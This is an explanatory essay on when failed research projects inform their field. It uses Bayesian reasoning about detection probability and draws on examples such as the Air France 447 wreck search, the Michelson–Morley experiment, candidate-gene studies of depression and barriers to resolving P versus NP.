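# Informative failure in research: when a failed project or organisation helps its field, and how to tell

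## What is an informative failure, and why might one help a field?

An informative failure is a failed research project that gives people good reason to change what they believe or do about the approach behind it. The idea matters because supporters of ambitious research often rely on it. When a bold plan fails after years of work, they say that other researchers now know where not to look. Physicists say this about searches that found nothing, and funding agencies say it about their riskier projects. People in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, say it about groups that dropped their main line of work.

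The idea that failure can help a field draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that science advances when researchers refute hypotheses. If he was right, one kind of failure is central to scientific progress. Ball, in *Why science needs to talk about failure*, adds that philosophers of science now treat refutation as only part of how science advances. Popper was also writing about hypotheses, whereas a research project depends on staff, a budget and many working assumptions, and can collapse without refuting anything.

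### What counts as failing

Even within science, "failure" has several senses. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, repeats a list by the philosopher and historian Schickore: omission, breakdown, not meeting one's goal, and personal failure. The argument about informative failure is about missed goals, so a failed project is one that did not reach its own research goal, whatever else it produced.

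Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser (2022), in *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science*, make much the same distinction. They exclude everyday laboratory mishaps, such as a miscalibrated instrument or a single disappointing run, because researchers can usually fix these or work around them. They count a project as failed when it ends without reaching its goal and no further step would fix it. The definition also covers a research agenda, which is a set of linked projects based on one idea of how to solve a problem.

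The definition is hard to apply. Researchers who see failure coming often change their goals, as Lehmann and colleagues concede, so a project that missed its original aim can look like a success in its final report. People also sometimes disagree about whether a project failed. Joseph Weber believed in the 1960s and 1970s that he had detected gravitational waves, but other physicists concluded that he had not. In contrast, the biophysicist Max Delbrück and his colleagues agreed that he never found what he had long looked for, a biological version of a principle that Niels Bohr had proposed for quantum mechanics.

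Someone who empties every pocket of a coat without finding their lost keys can stop thinking about the coat, because the search would very likely have found the keys if they were there. Someone who glances into a dark, cluttered garage and sees no keys knows about as much as before, because they could easily have missed them. A research project's failure is likewise more informative when the project had a high detection probability, which is the chance that it would have succeeded if its idea was workable. The coat search is an informative failure, while the garage search is an unproductive failure, one that leaves beliefs and decisions about the approach much as they were.

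The short essay *Convincing Failure* makes the same contrast for teams that build things. A team can't easily tell which of two approaches is better, so it picks one, and it fails. If the team built it badly, the next team has no better grounds for choosing between the two. If the team built it so well that others would probably not succeed even with more time, everybody can rule that approach out. According to *Ten Simple Rules to Win a Nobel Prize*, laboratory experiments usually fail because the researcher designed or ran them carelessly, or because their underlying assumptions were wrong. An outsider may be unable to tell which of these caused a failure.

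*Convincing Failure* is a little too strict in holding that a botched attempt shows only that the team was ineffective. A badly run project may still reveal that a necessary measurement costs ten times what anyone had budgeted, which a later team would want to know.

### Four events that go by the same name

People use "failure" for at least four different events, and an outsider can conclude different things from each.

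A null result is a test that did not find the effect or advantage it looked for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported one when sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a neural network's internal activity into readable parts, did worse than a simpler method. A null result need not mean that a project failed. In *When Scientists Find Nothing*, Yiu quotes the Princeton physicist Peter Meyers as explaining that physicists who look for something and cannot find it publish a limit, and that nobody thinks this odd. Suppose a theory predicts at least one treasure under every 1,000 rocks in some area. A team that turns over 2,000 rocks and finds nothing has good evidence against the theory, and if the team only wanted to test the theory, its project succeeded. The same result is almost no evidence against a rival theory that predicts one treasure per million rocks.

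An impossibility proof, which physicists call a no-go theorem, is a formal demonstration that a method cannot reach its goal under stated assumptions. As *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines it, the argument shows that a set of assumptions is jointly incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption has to go. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, separates the parts that can give way: the goal (G), the physical assumptions (P), the mathematics that represents them (M), the framework in which the theorist works (F), and any background physics that the theorist also relies on (B). Since they contradict one another when taken together, what follows is

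not-G or not-P or not-M or not-F or not-B.

Researchers tend to read this as plain "not-G", because the goal is the only item on the list that nobody has yet established. Dardashti's main example is a theorem that Coleman and Mandula published in 1967. It seemed to rule out any interesting combination of the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries of particles, and most work on combining them stopped. Within seven years, three groups with other aims had combined them. The theorem relied on a mathematical structure narrower than the problem required. An impossibility proof comes closer than a null result to establishing a dead end, a line of research that cannot reach its goal however well people carry it out, but that conclusion is only as secure as the other four items.

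When the leaders of a research agenda give it up, they announce a decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, did so in its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), which described one of MIRI's projects as having "largely failed". Leaders usually know the work better than anyone else, so their verdict carries some weight. But their loss of hope also reflects what else they could be doing, and perhaps who has left the team and how long they have worked on the agenda.

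An organisation can close for reasons unrelated to its ideas, such as a donor withdrawing, the founders falling out, or a host university ending the arrangement. It can also close because its research failed, or because it finished what it set out to do. A closure alone is therefore poor evidence about any approach, although it is the event that outsiders notice most easily. Sometimes null results accumulate, the leaders drop the agenda, and the organisation then closes, which tempts people to infer from a closure that the idea was refuted.

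### The argument in six steps

Spelled out, the case for informative failure runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows which approaches to the problem will work.
2. An ambitious project tries an approach that others only discuss.
3. The project fails, and the failure lowers the odds of that approach or exposes an obstacle to it.
4. Other researchers learn of the failure.
5. They move their effort to something more promising.
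6. The field gains more from that move than the project cost.

The argument has six steps and fails if any of them fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the earlier steps hold. The chance that the whole argument holds is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, it is still only about 53 per cent.

Researchers usually don't know in advance that an approach will fail. Lehmann and colleagues observe that those at the edge of a field are unsure about the nature of the problem, whether it has a solution, how to find one, and whether they themselves are able to. But sometimes specialists already knew that an approach was hopeless, and then only its funders learn anything from the failure. In *Right Kind of Wrong*, Edmondson praises failures that bring knowledge nobody could have gained any other way. By that demanding standard,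 a large project deserves little credit for finding an obstacle that a month of reading or a small pilot would have exposed.

Trouble with the second step is easier to overlook. A team that set out to test a bold idea may end up building a less ambitious version that its funders would accept or its staff could manage. When that version fails, the bold idea is about as untested as before.

For a failure to help a field, other researchers must also learn of it. Ball complains that researchers waste time and money trying things that others have already shown will not work. Lehmann and colleagues hold that a failure to close a gap in knowledge may itself be a relevant contribution to a field, provided that the failure and what people know of its causes affect later research. This standard is stricter than publication, and it seems the right one, because even a widely read account of a failure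 does not help a field if nobody changes their plans.

The last step compares what the field gained with what it gave up, and people can misstate both. What the field gave up includes whatever the same researchers and money would have produced elsewhere. The gain should include only what came from learning about the approach. A failed project may also produce useful software, a good side result or well-trained people. A fair judgement of the project should count these, but the project could have produced all of them without anyone learning whether its central idea was sound.

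This argument is different from another defence of taking risks. High-risk research, Ball points out, should by definition have a high failure rate. Russell (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, draws on 11 years at DARPA and similar agencies, which the United States government set up to fund ambitious technology, and puts the unofficial consensus on their success rate at around 5 to 30 per cent of programmes. A funder can defend that record by saying that the rare successes are valuable enough to justify the whole portfolio, even if all the other projects are unproductive failures. The argument for informative failure also claims that the failed projects themselves produce something of value. Russell wants agencies to aim for this as well, and asks whether they can make a bet useful even when the idea does not work.

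### What a clearer field looks like

Supporters of a failed project often say that it clarified the landscape of its field. This can mean that researchers have fewer options to consider, can describe an obstacle better, or can rank the remaining options better.

Ruling out an option helps more when there are few of them. Yiu imagines a raven in one of two boxes, where opening the empty box is enough to locate the bird. With a million boxes, opening an empty one only raises the chance for each of the others from one in 1,000,000 to one in 999,999. Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of materials for a light bulb filament, including beard hair, and the failure of beard hair cannot have brought anybody much closer to the carbonised bamboo he eventually patented. A failure is more useful when it rules out a whole class of options at once. No-go theorems do this in physics, and Hossenfelder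 (2010) remarks in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that physicists both love and hate them for reducing the space of theories they have to consider.

Knowing about an obstacle can help researchers even if they keep working on the problem. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch argued this in a 1989 paper on distributed computing, the study of systems in which several machines have to coordinate; the blog post *what good are impossibility results* reproduces the passage. She wrote that the most obvious use of an impossibility proof is to show people when to stop trying. But she expected most developers to carry on, and did not think this necessarily made them obstinate. If they cannot guarantee a result absolutely, they may settle for one that holds with sufficiently high probability, which leads them to state more exactly what their system achieves. Some theorists went further and designed algorithms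 that make random choices, to get around minimum resource requirements that others had proved for algorithms without them. They could do this because someone had written down the assumptions behind those proofs.

A better ranking of rival explanations is the most modest of these gains, and possibly the most common. Barwich's example is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one complex thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. Neuroscientists never disproved the idea but mostly drifted away from it. Barwich argues for explicitly treating it as a failure, because this shows how it differs from a rival account in which small groups of cells respond together and build up associations through learning. She does not rule out that someone will find a grandmother cell one day, but she claims that researchers choose better among the available explanations once they see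 what they lose by holding on to one that is losing support.

### The sceptic's worry

Anyone whose project has failed can say "we learned a lot", and this is nearly always true in some sense, if only because everyone now knows that these people did not succeed with this budget in these years. Without some test, though, the phrase is an excuse. Sceptics object that it fits every failure, so it cannot pick out the ones that helped, and that the people who use it are often the ones who spent the money.

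Schuol (2026), in *Failure in Science*, treats failure as something people attribute rather than an objective fact, and concludes that they can always deny it or even strategically avoid it. A team that set out to solve a problem can decide afterwards that it had meant to explore an approach, and by that standard it has not failed.

Russell, who does not oppose taking risks, shares much of this concern. He contrasts "intelligible failure", which an agency can use to find a way forward, with failure from carelessness or low standards, where there is "no way to know how or even if it contributed to real progress". He also sees why agencies might prefer to leave the matter vague, since critics cannot attack an agency over something it never arranged to find out.

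The sceptic can accept that failures sometimes help, and the lack of a test is as much a problem for critics as for supporters. Someone who disliked an approach from the start can claim that any setback shows it doesn't work, on no better evidence than the team has for saying that it learned a lot. Both need to support their claims with details that other people can check: which approach the project tried, how promising researchers thought it was beforehand, what went wrong, and who is now doing something different as a result.

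## How much does a failure say about the idea that was tried?

How far a failure should change anyone's mind depends mainly on two numbers. The prior, p, is the probability that people gave to the idea being workable before the project began. The project's detection probability, d, was high in the search of the coat and low in the glance into the garage. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability that the idea is workable given that the project failed.

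### The arithmetic of a failed test

Assume for now that an unworkable idea always fails. A project can then fail in two ways:

- The idea is workable but the project misses it. The chance of this is p(1 − d).
- The idea is unworkable. The chance of this is 1 − p, and failure is then certain.

Together these make the overall chance of failure p(1 − d) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − pd. The posterior is the share of that total that comes from workable ideas:

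posterior = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p = 0.3, so that 300 of 1,000 projects rest on workable ideas. The other 700 all fail. If d = 0.9, 270 of the 300 succeed and 30 fail. Workable ideas then account for 30 of the 730 failures, so a failure lowers the probability that the idea is workable from 0.3 to a posterior of about 0.04. If d = 0.2, only 60 of the 300 succeed. Workable ideas then account for 240 of the 940 failures, and a failure lowers the probability only to about 0.26.

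The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because a failure multiplies the odds on the idea by 1 − d. It takes about ten independent failures at d = 0.2 to match one at d = 0.9, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. If ten groups all rely on the same faulty instrument, their failures aren't independent, and the later ones add very little evidence.

How far a failure lowers confidence in an idea also depends on the prior. With d = 0.9, the probability that an unlikely idea is right falls from 0.05 to about 0.005, while that of a likely one falls from 0.9 to about 0.47. For that value of d, the fall is largest when the prior is about 0.76. A funder that backs ideas few people believe in can therefore expect its failures to shift opinion only a little.

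People often run tests in which an unworkable idea can look like a success. If the chance of this is f, the overall chance of failure is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f), and a failure is weaker evidence against the idea than it would be if unworkable ideas always failed. If f equals d, a failure is no evidence at all, because workable and unworkable ideas fail equally often.

All of this is easy given a value for d, but researchers can rarely look that value up, and they can get it badly wrong even when testing for something as concrete as a sound in the water.

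### The search for Air France 447

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, worked out from the aircraft's last automatic messages that it must have come down within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of its last reported position. According to the BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the area to search was a circle of more than 17,000 square kilometres over a rugged, poorly mapped seabed. Ships and aircraft took until 6 June to find the first floating debris.

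Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have started pinging on contact with water and continued for at least 30 days. Two tugs towed US Navy hydrophones, or underwater microphones, back and forth across the area until 10 July, but the operators heard nothing. The bureau later calculated that one hydrophone had passed within about 2,350 metres of one of the beacons on 22 June and about 2,000 metres on 23 June. Each time it had stayed within 2,500 metres for half an hour, so in theory an operator could have heard the beacon.

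After the hydrophone search, the bureau rated how reliably each piece of equipment had covered each part of the area. It gave the towed hydrophones a very good rating everywhere, but it assumed that the beacons worked. In effect, the bureau had set d high on an assumption it could not check.

Two more searches failed. In August 2009 a ship towing sonar searched 1,230 square kilometres south of the last known position. In April and May 2010 two ships searched nearly 6,300 more, starting with a rectangle that a group of oceanographers had given a 95 per cent chance of containing the wreck. The oceanographers had used estimates of wind and current to trace floating bodies and debris back to where they would have been at the time of the crash.

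During the 2010 search, the French Navy also announced that a submarine's recordings from the previous summer appeared to contain the beacons' signal. The bureau diverted a ship for six days to search about 300 square kilometres, but it was a false alarm, and the wreck later turned up 40 nautical miles from that area.

In July 2010 the bureau asked Metron, an American company that plans searches, to map where the wreck was likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they did it. They represented the possible positions by 75,000 points and drew them from a mixture of three distributions:

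- With 35 per cent of the weight, the wreck was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.
- Another 35 per cent went to a pattern from nine earlier accidents, in which aircraft that lost control at cruising height had all come down within 20 nautical miles.
- The remaining 30 per cent went to the team's own backward-drift calculation, which it trusted less because the currents were so uncertain.

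For each failed search, the team multiplied the weight of every point by 1 − d, where d was the chance that the search would have found the wreck if it had been there. The team then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This applies the rule above to 75,000 rival ideas about where the wreck lay.

The hard part was choosing d. For a hydrophone passing within 1,730 metres of a working beacon, the team used 0.9, and it would not go higher because manufacturers' and operators' figures had tended to be optimistic in past searches. It then gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was

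(0.99 × 0.64) + (0.9 × 0.32) = 0.92.

Here 0.64 is the chance that both beacons survived, 0.32 is the chance that exactly one did, and 0.99 is the chance of hearing at least one of two working beacons. But the beacons may have been so close together that either both would survive the crash or neither would. In that case the chance was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The team gave a quarter of the weight to the case where the beacons survived or failed independently and three quarters to the case where they survived or failed together, which gave 0.77.

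Silence therefore multiplied the weight of any point along the hydrophones' route by 0.23. If the team had assumed that both beacons were working, the multiplier would have been 0.01, and the wreck's true position would have had almost no weight on the map.

The team discounted the surface search even more heavily. In theory, the search aircraft should have spotted something well before the sixth day. Since they had not, the team estimated a 70 per cent chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. It treated the surprising failure as evidence about the quality of the search as well as the position of the wreck.

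The analysts thought even 0.77 was too high. Stone recalled in *In Search of AF 447* (2011) that data from past crashes showed such beacons to be highly reliable, and that both were very unlikely to fail. The team still had doubts, and before the wreck was found it drew a second map that assumed neither beacon had worked and so left the hydrophone search out of the calculation. Stone, Keller and colleagues report in *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* that, on the main estimate, the underwater searches had a 58 per cent chance of finding the wreck by the end of May 2010. If the beacons had failed, the chance was only 29 per cent.

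The next search started on 25 March 2011 near the centre of the circle and skipped the areas that sonar had already covered. On 3 April, the crew identified the wreck 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, in an area that the hydrophones had crossed in 2009. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of the second map.

Stone and colleagues believe that this kind of analysis would have improved the 2010 search, and that its absence delayed the discovery by up to a year. They worked for Metron, the company that did the analysis, and one success cannot show that a method is reliable. The BEA credits its own review of the earlier searches, "reinforced" by Metron's study. Still, the 2010 search took 52 days on site and cost €12 million, while the search that found the wreck took 15 days and cost about €4 million.

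### How the team should have treated the silence

Lawrence Stone, Metron's chief scientist, later criticised his team for drawing two maps. In his *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), he wrote that it would have been better to use a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of wreck position and beacon state. The bureau would then have had a single map and an estimate of the probability that the beacons had failed. He repeated the criticism in the lecture slides *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (2017).

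An example with round numbers shows what a joint distribution adds. Suppose the wreck has a 50 per cent chance of lying along the hydrophones' route. The team's figures imply a 16 per cent chance that both beacons are dead. If the hydrophones detect nothing, the chance that the wreck is on the route falls to about 19 per cent, and the chance that both beacons are dead rises to about 26 per cent.

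Now suppose that a sonar search covers half of the remaining area, with d = 0.9, and also fails. The chance that the wreck is on the route rises again to about 29 per cent, and the chance of dead beacons rises to about 32 per cent. The sonar search took place somewhere else and did not depend on the beacons, but its failure makes the earlier silence less convincing as evidence against the route. Similarly, if a research idea fails one test and its main rivals then fail as well, it may be time to ask whether the first test was any good.

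A joint distribution would not have redirected the search by itself. With the team's own figures, it produces the same map of positions as the first of the two maps, but the team later called the second one "remarkably accurate". The advantage of a joint distribution is that anyone who distrusted the beacons more than those figures implied would have had to say by how much, and could then have seen what difference that made.

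### Which part of the plan failed?

The silence could have meant that the wreck was elsewhere, that the beacons were dead, or that the sound had not carried. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a failed test in physics always leaves several possible explanations in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that physicists cannot derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone. They also rely on other theories and on beliefs about how their instruments work. A failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but, in Duhem's words, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

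One of Duhem's examples was an experiment by the physicist Léon Foucault. Some physicists thought that light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied the reverse, and Foucault's result favoured it. Duhem argued that the experiment counted against the whole system of assumptions that Newton and his successors had used, so it did not refute the particle hypothesis itself. He thought physicists could have built a different system on that hypothesis if they had cared to.

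In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs. He did not think every such change was reasonable, and he expected people to prefer the one that disturbed their other beliefs least. Philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to keep the main idea and blame another assumption. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. The calculations of John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier later tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed an unseen planet called Vulcan. Gershman (2019) recounts that many astronomers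 reported seeing it and that Le Verrier died convinced it existed. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without another planet. Astronomers could not have known from the failed predictions alone which of the two proposed planets was real.

A research project tests an idea together with the skill of the staff, the size of the budget, the tools and the way the team measures success. Suppose, considering only the idea and its execution, that the idea has a prior probability of 0.3 of being workable and that execution has a probability of 0.5 of being good. A workable idea succeeds with probability 0.8 if execution is good and never succeeds if execution is poor. The overall probability that a workable idea succeeds is then d = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and failure lowers the probability that the idea is workable from 0.3 to 0.18/0.88, or about 0.20. Failure also lowers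 the probability that execution was good, from 0.5 to about 0.43.

How people divide the blame for a failure between the idea and its execution depends on what they believed beforehand. A supporter who first gave the idea a 0.9 chance of being good still gives it 0.84 after the failure, but now gives only a 0.22 chance that the execution was good. The supporter therefore mostly blames the team. Someone who started with less confidence in the idea would blame it more, even if they saw the same failure, made the same assumptions about execution and also did the sums correctly.

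This is why some philosophers doubt that Bayes' rule solves the problem. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think no solution exists, and proposes a different Bayesian one. For research projects, the practical difficulty is that the probabilities people put in determine how the blame is divided, so they need separate evidence about the execution to settle the argument.

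### What a postmortem adds

A postmortem is a written account of what happened in a project and why, made after the project ends. In the example above, a postmortem that shows execution was good raises d from 0.4 to 0.8, and the probability that the idea is workable drops to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. If the postmortem shows that execution was poor, the project would have failed whether or not the idea was workable, so the probability returns to 0.3.

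| Probability that the idea is workable | Sceptic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| After failure alone | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| After failure, with good execution | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| After failure, with poor execution | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The sceptic's 0.20 is an average of 0.08 and 0.30, weighted by how likely each finding is. Anyone who hears only that the project failed therefore ends up between two quite different conclusions. Evidence of poor execution should then make them more hopeful about the idea than they were when they first heard of the failure.

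That gives teams an incentive to misreport how well they executed. A founder who still believes in the idea has a reason to blame bad management, while a manager who cares more about looking competent has a reason to blame the idea. Suppose that teams that executed poorly always admit it, and that half of the teams that executed well also claim they did poorly. A report of poor execution then brings the sceptic back only to about 0.24, instead of 0.30. A report of good execution still takes the sceptic down to 0.08, because in this example only teams that executed well make one.

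Independent checks help more than candour does. The sonar crew in August 2009 picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, which confirmed that their equipment could find a debris field. The hydrophone crews also tested their receivers on site, but they had no way of testing the beacons. Researchers can often arrange a similar check by running their method on a problem whose answer they already know. If the method misses an effect that is known to exist, its failure to find a doubtful one is little evidence that the effect is absent.

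Some questions stay open even after a careful inquiry. The BEA recovered one of the two beacons, and that beacon gave no proper signal even with a new battery. Stone and colleagues take this as a sign that the crash damaged both beacons. The BEA considers the test inconclusive because the beacon had spent almost two years under water. In a seminar paper, BEA investigators (2012) added that the damage may have been chemical, and that the recorder's casing may weaken the signal in some directions. The hydrophone crews had not recorded the raw sound, so nobody could check it later for a faint ping. In research, too, the people closest to a failure can be unsure of its cause, as MIRI was about its own.

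### How far a failure reaches

The wreck of flight 447 had to be somewhere in the search circle, so each stretch of seabed found empty made it more likely that the wreck was in the rest. In most research, there is no guarantee that any of the approaches being considered will work, so one failure can raise the probability that none of them will.

How far a failure should lower confidence in a similar approach depends on what the two have in common. Suppose approaches A and B both need the same assumption to be true, and it has an even chance of being true. Neither can work if it is false, but if it is true, each has an independent 0.6 chance of being workable, so each starts with a 0.3 chance overall. If a team tests A with d = 0.9 and fails, A's chance of being workable drops to 0.04. The chance that the shared assumption is true drops from 0.5 to about 0.32, which lowers B's chance from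 0.3 to about 0.19, although nobody has tested B.

A postmortem could greatly raise or lower B's chance of success. If A failed because the shared assumption was false, B is hopeless, and so is every other idea that needs the assumption. If the team established that the assumption was true and A failed for reasons specific to A, B's chance doubles to 0.6. "We now know where not to look" might then be quite wrong, since the best idea to try next could be very similar to the one that failed.

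Critics of an approach tend to define it broadly, so that one failure counts against a whole family of methods, while its supporters define it narrowly. Metron's analysts could avoid that dispute because they had a stated range. If a hydrophone detected nothing, that counted against positions within 1,730 metres of its path. Research ideas have no such measure of distance between them. The nearest equivalent is a list of the assumptions the project tested, which other people can compare with the assumptions in their own plans.

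Besides making an idea less probable, a failure can identify an obstacle that affects other attempts. When sonar found nothing in the oceanographers' rectangle, that part of the seabed became a less likely location for the wreck, which mattered only to people looking for this aircraft. The BEA also asked why the drift estimates had been so poor, and its answers apply to other searches. Nobody had measured the surface currents thoroughly enough in the first five days, and a seasonal current that was starting up made them hard to model. The early estimates of where the aircraft had come down differed by about 100 km. The BEA recommended that search aircraft carry drift buoys and drop them on arrival.

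Knowing the obstacle can even justify trying the same idea again, because removing the obstacle raises d, which would make another failure more informative. Whether the second attempt is worth the resources is a separate question, which depends on what people would do differently once they had the result.

But a diagnosis needs its own evidence. In December 2009, more than a year before anyone found the wreck, the bureau recommended that beacons transmit for 90 days instead of 30. That would give future search crews more time to cover a large area, but it would not have helped here if the crash had disabled both beacons. The case for drift buoys was stronger because the bureau had tested the explanation behind it. In June 2010, at the bureau's request, the French Navy dropped nine buoys over the area where the aircraft had probably come down. Eight worked, and their tracks showed currents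 so turbulent that predicting drift there was very difficult.

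## When have failures in science narrowed the search, and when have they misled it?

After a failed test, scientists have sometimes moved to better ideas and sometimes dropped a good one.

### The ether that nobody could detect

In the 1880s most physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the ether, much as sound travels through air. The physicist Augustin Fresnel had assumed that the ether stays at rest while the Earth moves through it at about 30 kilometres per second. If he was right, light sent along the direction of the Earth's motion and back should take slightly longer than light sent the same distance at right angles to that motion and back.

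The American physicist Albert Michelson built an instrument to detect the difference. It split a beam of light, sent the two halves along arms at right angles, and recombined them into a pattern of bright and dark bands called fringes. Turning the instrument through 90 degrees would swap the roles of the arms and move the fringes. As a fraction of the distance between fringes, the expected movement was

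shift = 2D × (v/V)²

where D is the length of each arm in wavelengths of light, v is the Earth's speed and V is the speed of light. Since v/V is about 1/10,000, the shift was tiny. In Michelson's first instrument, which he used in 1881, the arms were about two million wavelengths long and the expected shift was 0.04 of a fringe.

Michelson found no such shift, but he could easily have missed one. Vibration hid the fringes most of the time, even at two in the morning. He had also made a mistake in the theory, so he expected a shift twice as large as he should have. Physicists therefore had good reason to doubt his conclusion.

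In 1887, Michelson and Morley reported a much stronger test in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*. They mounted the mirrors on a stone slab 1.5 metres square and floated it on mercury so it would turn smoothly. They reflected the light back and forth several times to make its path about ten times as long, which raised the expected shift to 0.4 of a fringe. In three midday and three evening sessions that July, they turned the slab through six slow revolutions and read the position of the fringes at 16 points on each. The actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected one, and probably less than a fortieth. Because the shift depends on the square of the speed, the Earth was probably moving through the ether at less than a sixth of its orbital speed.

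Michelson and Morley considered that small enough to refute Fresnel's account of how starlight reaches a moving Earth. They did not conclude that there was no ether. The motion of the whole solar system might by chance have cancelled the Earth's that July, so they promised to repeat the experiment every three months, but never did. They also thought that the Earth might carry the nearby ether along with it, and suggested trying again on a mountain top.

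Other physicists kept the motionless ether. George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 proposed that objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect the experiment was designed to detect. In 1905 Einstein's special theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary, though historians still disagree about how much the experiment influenced him.

The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 was not the main reason for Michelson's Nobel Prize in 1907. According to the historian Moyer, one of the main reasons was other work with Morley, using the same instrument to study wavelengths of light as a standard of length. Miller (1933) was still arguing for a small ether drift, based on his own repetitions of the experiment. In 1955 other physicists reanalysed his data and attributed the apparent drift to temperature differences.

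The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 quickly narrowed the search in one respect, because anyone who believed in a motionless ether now had to explain why the expected shift in the interference pattern was missing. But physicists took another 18 years, and needed a new theory, to work out which assumption to drop. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this episode to argue that people recognise a test as decisive only long afterwards.

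### Eighteen genes for depression

Researchers studying the genetics of depression had a different problem, because for years their tests seemed to succeed. Depression runs in families, and in the 1990s many researchers looked for the genes responsible. Reading a person's DNA was expensive, so they picked "candidate genes" that seemed biologically likely to matter. A favourite was SLC6A4, which affects how nerve cells recycle the chemical messenger serotonin. They compared variants of these genes in people with and without depression, often in only a few hundred people. They also tested whether a variant raised the risk only for people who had been through stressful events. In 2003, a famous study of 847 New Zealanders reported such an effect for SLC6A4.

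Small studies of unlikely guesses produce many false successes. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 candidate variants really affect depression, and that a small study detects a real effect 10 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one for 5 per cent of the variants that have none. If researchers test all 1,000 variants, they will find one of the real effects and about 50 false ones. If they also test each variant using ten independent combinations of definitions of depression and stress, a variant with no effect has a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false success.

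In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes, each of which researchers had studied at least ten times for a link to depression. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They registered their analyses in advance, used several definitions of depression, and looked for direct effects and for effects that depended on a person's circumstances. They found no clear evidence linking any of the 18 genes to depression, and as a group these genes were no more closely associated with it than other genes. They concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that the many associations reported in the literature were probably false positives.

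Border and colleagues used such large samples that they would almost certainly have found effects of the size that earlier studies had reported. Their failure to find them is therefore strong evidence against those claims. Genes could still influence depression through many variants that each have a very small effect. The finding also doesn't apply to every disease. As Medical Xpress' *Study debunks 'depression genes' hypotheses* (2019) points out, researchers have clearly linked individual genes to the risk of breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

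Many geneticists had already moved to genome-wide association studies, which compare variants across the whole genome without guessing in advance which ones matter. These studies involve roughly a million independent tests, so geneticists divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by a million and accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. This approach failed at first too. In 2013 a consortium compared 9,240 people with depression to a similar number without it, and found no variant that met the threshold. Its members thought the sample was too small to detect weak effects, so they collected more data. In 2018, with about 135,000 cases, they reported 44 regions of the genome associated with depression.

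The geneticists could defend persisting because they had a specific reason to think d was low, and a way to raise it. After 2019, supporters of candidate genes could no longer make that defence. Border and colleagues did not start the move to genome-wide studies, but interest in candidate genes was still strong when they ran their test, so their result was informative to researchers who had not yet moved.

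### Three barriers to settling P versus NP

Mathematicians sometimes learn more from a failure by proving why it happened. The best-known examples concern P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku, but nobody knows a fast way to solve sudokus of every size. The question is whether P and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are not.

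Early attempts relied on methods that don't examine how a program works. They use the fact that one machine can run another and then give the opposite answer. Such arguments still hold if every machine can consult the same "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed kind in a single step.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described two oracles. The first is so powerful that machines with access to it can quickly solve anything they can quickly check, so P and NP are the same. With the second, a machine can confirm an answer with one question but may need an enormous number of questions to find it, so P and NP differ.

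If somebody proved P ≠ NP by an argument that works whichever oracle the machines share, the argument would also apply to machines with the first oracle, where its conclusion is false. A proof of P = NP that worked with every oracle would fail in the same way with the second. No argument of this kind can therefore settle the question, and nobody needs to try such arguments one at a time.

Researchers could still look for a proof with at least one step that fails when machines have an oracle. They soon found such proofs for other problems. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser used an oracle to show that the standard methods could not prove a claim about interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. About two years later, Fortnow and three other researchers proved the claim by translating logical formulas into polynomials. Anyone who took the oracle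 result as a sign that the claim was false would have given up too soon.

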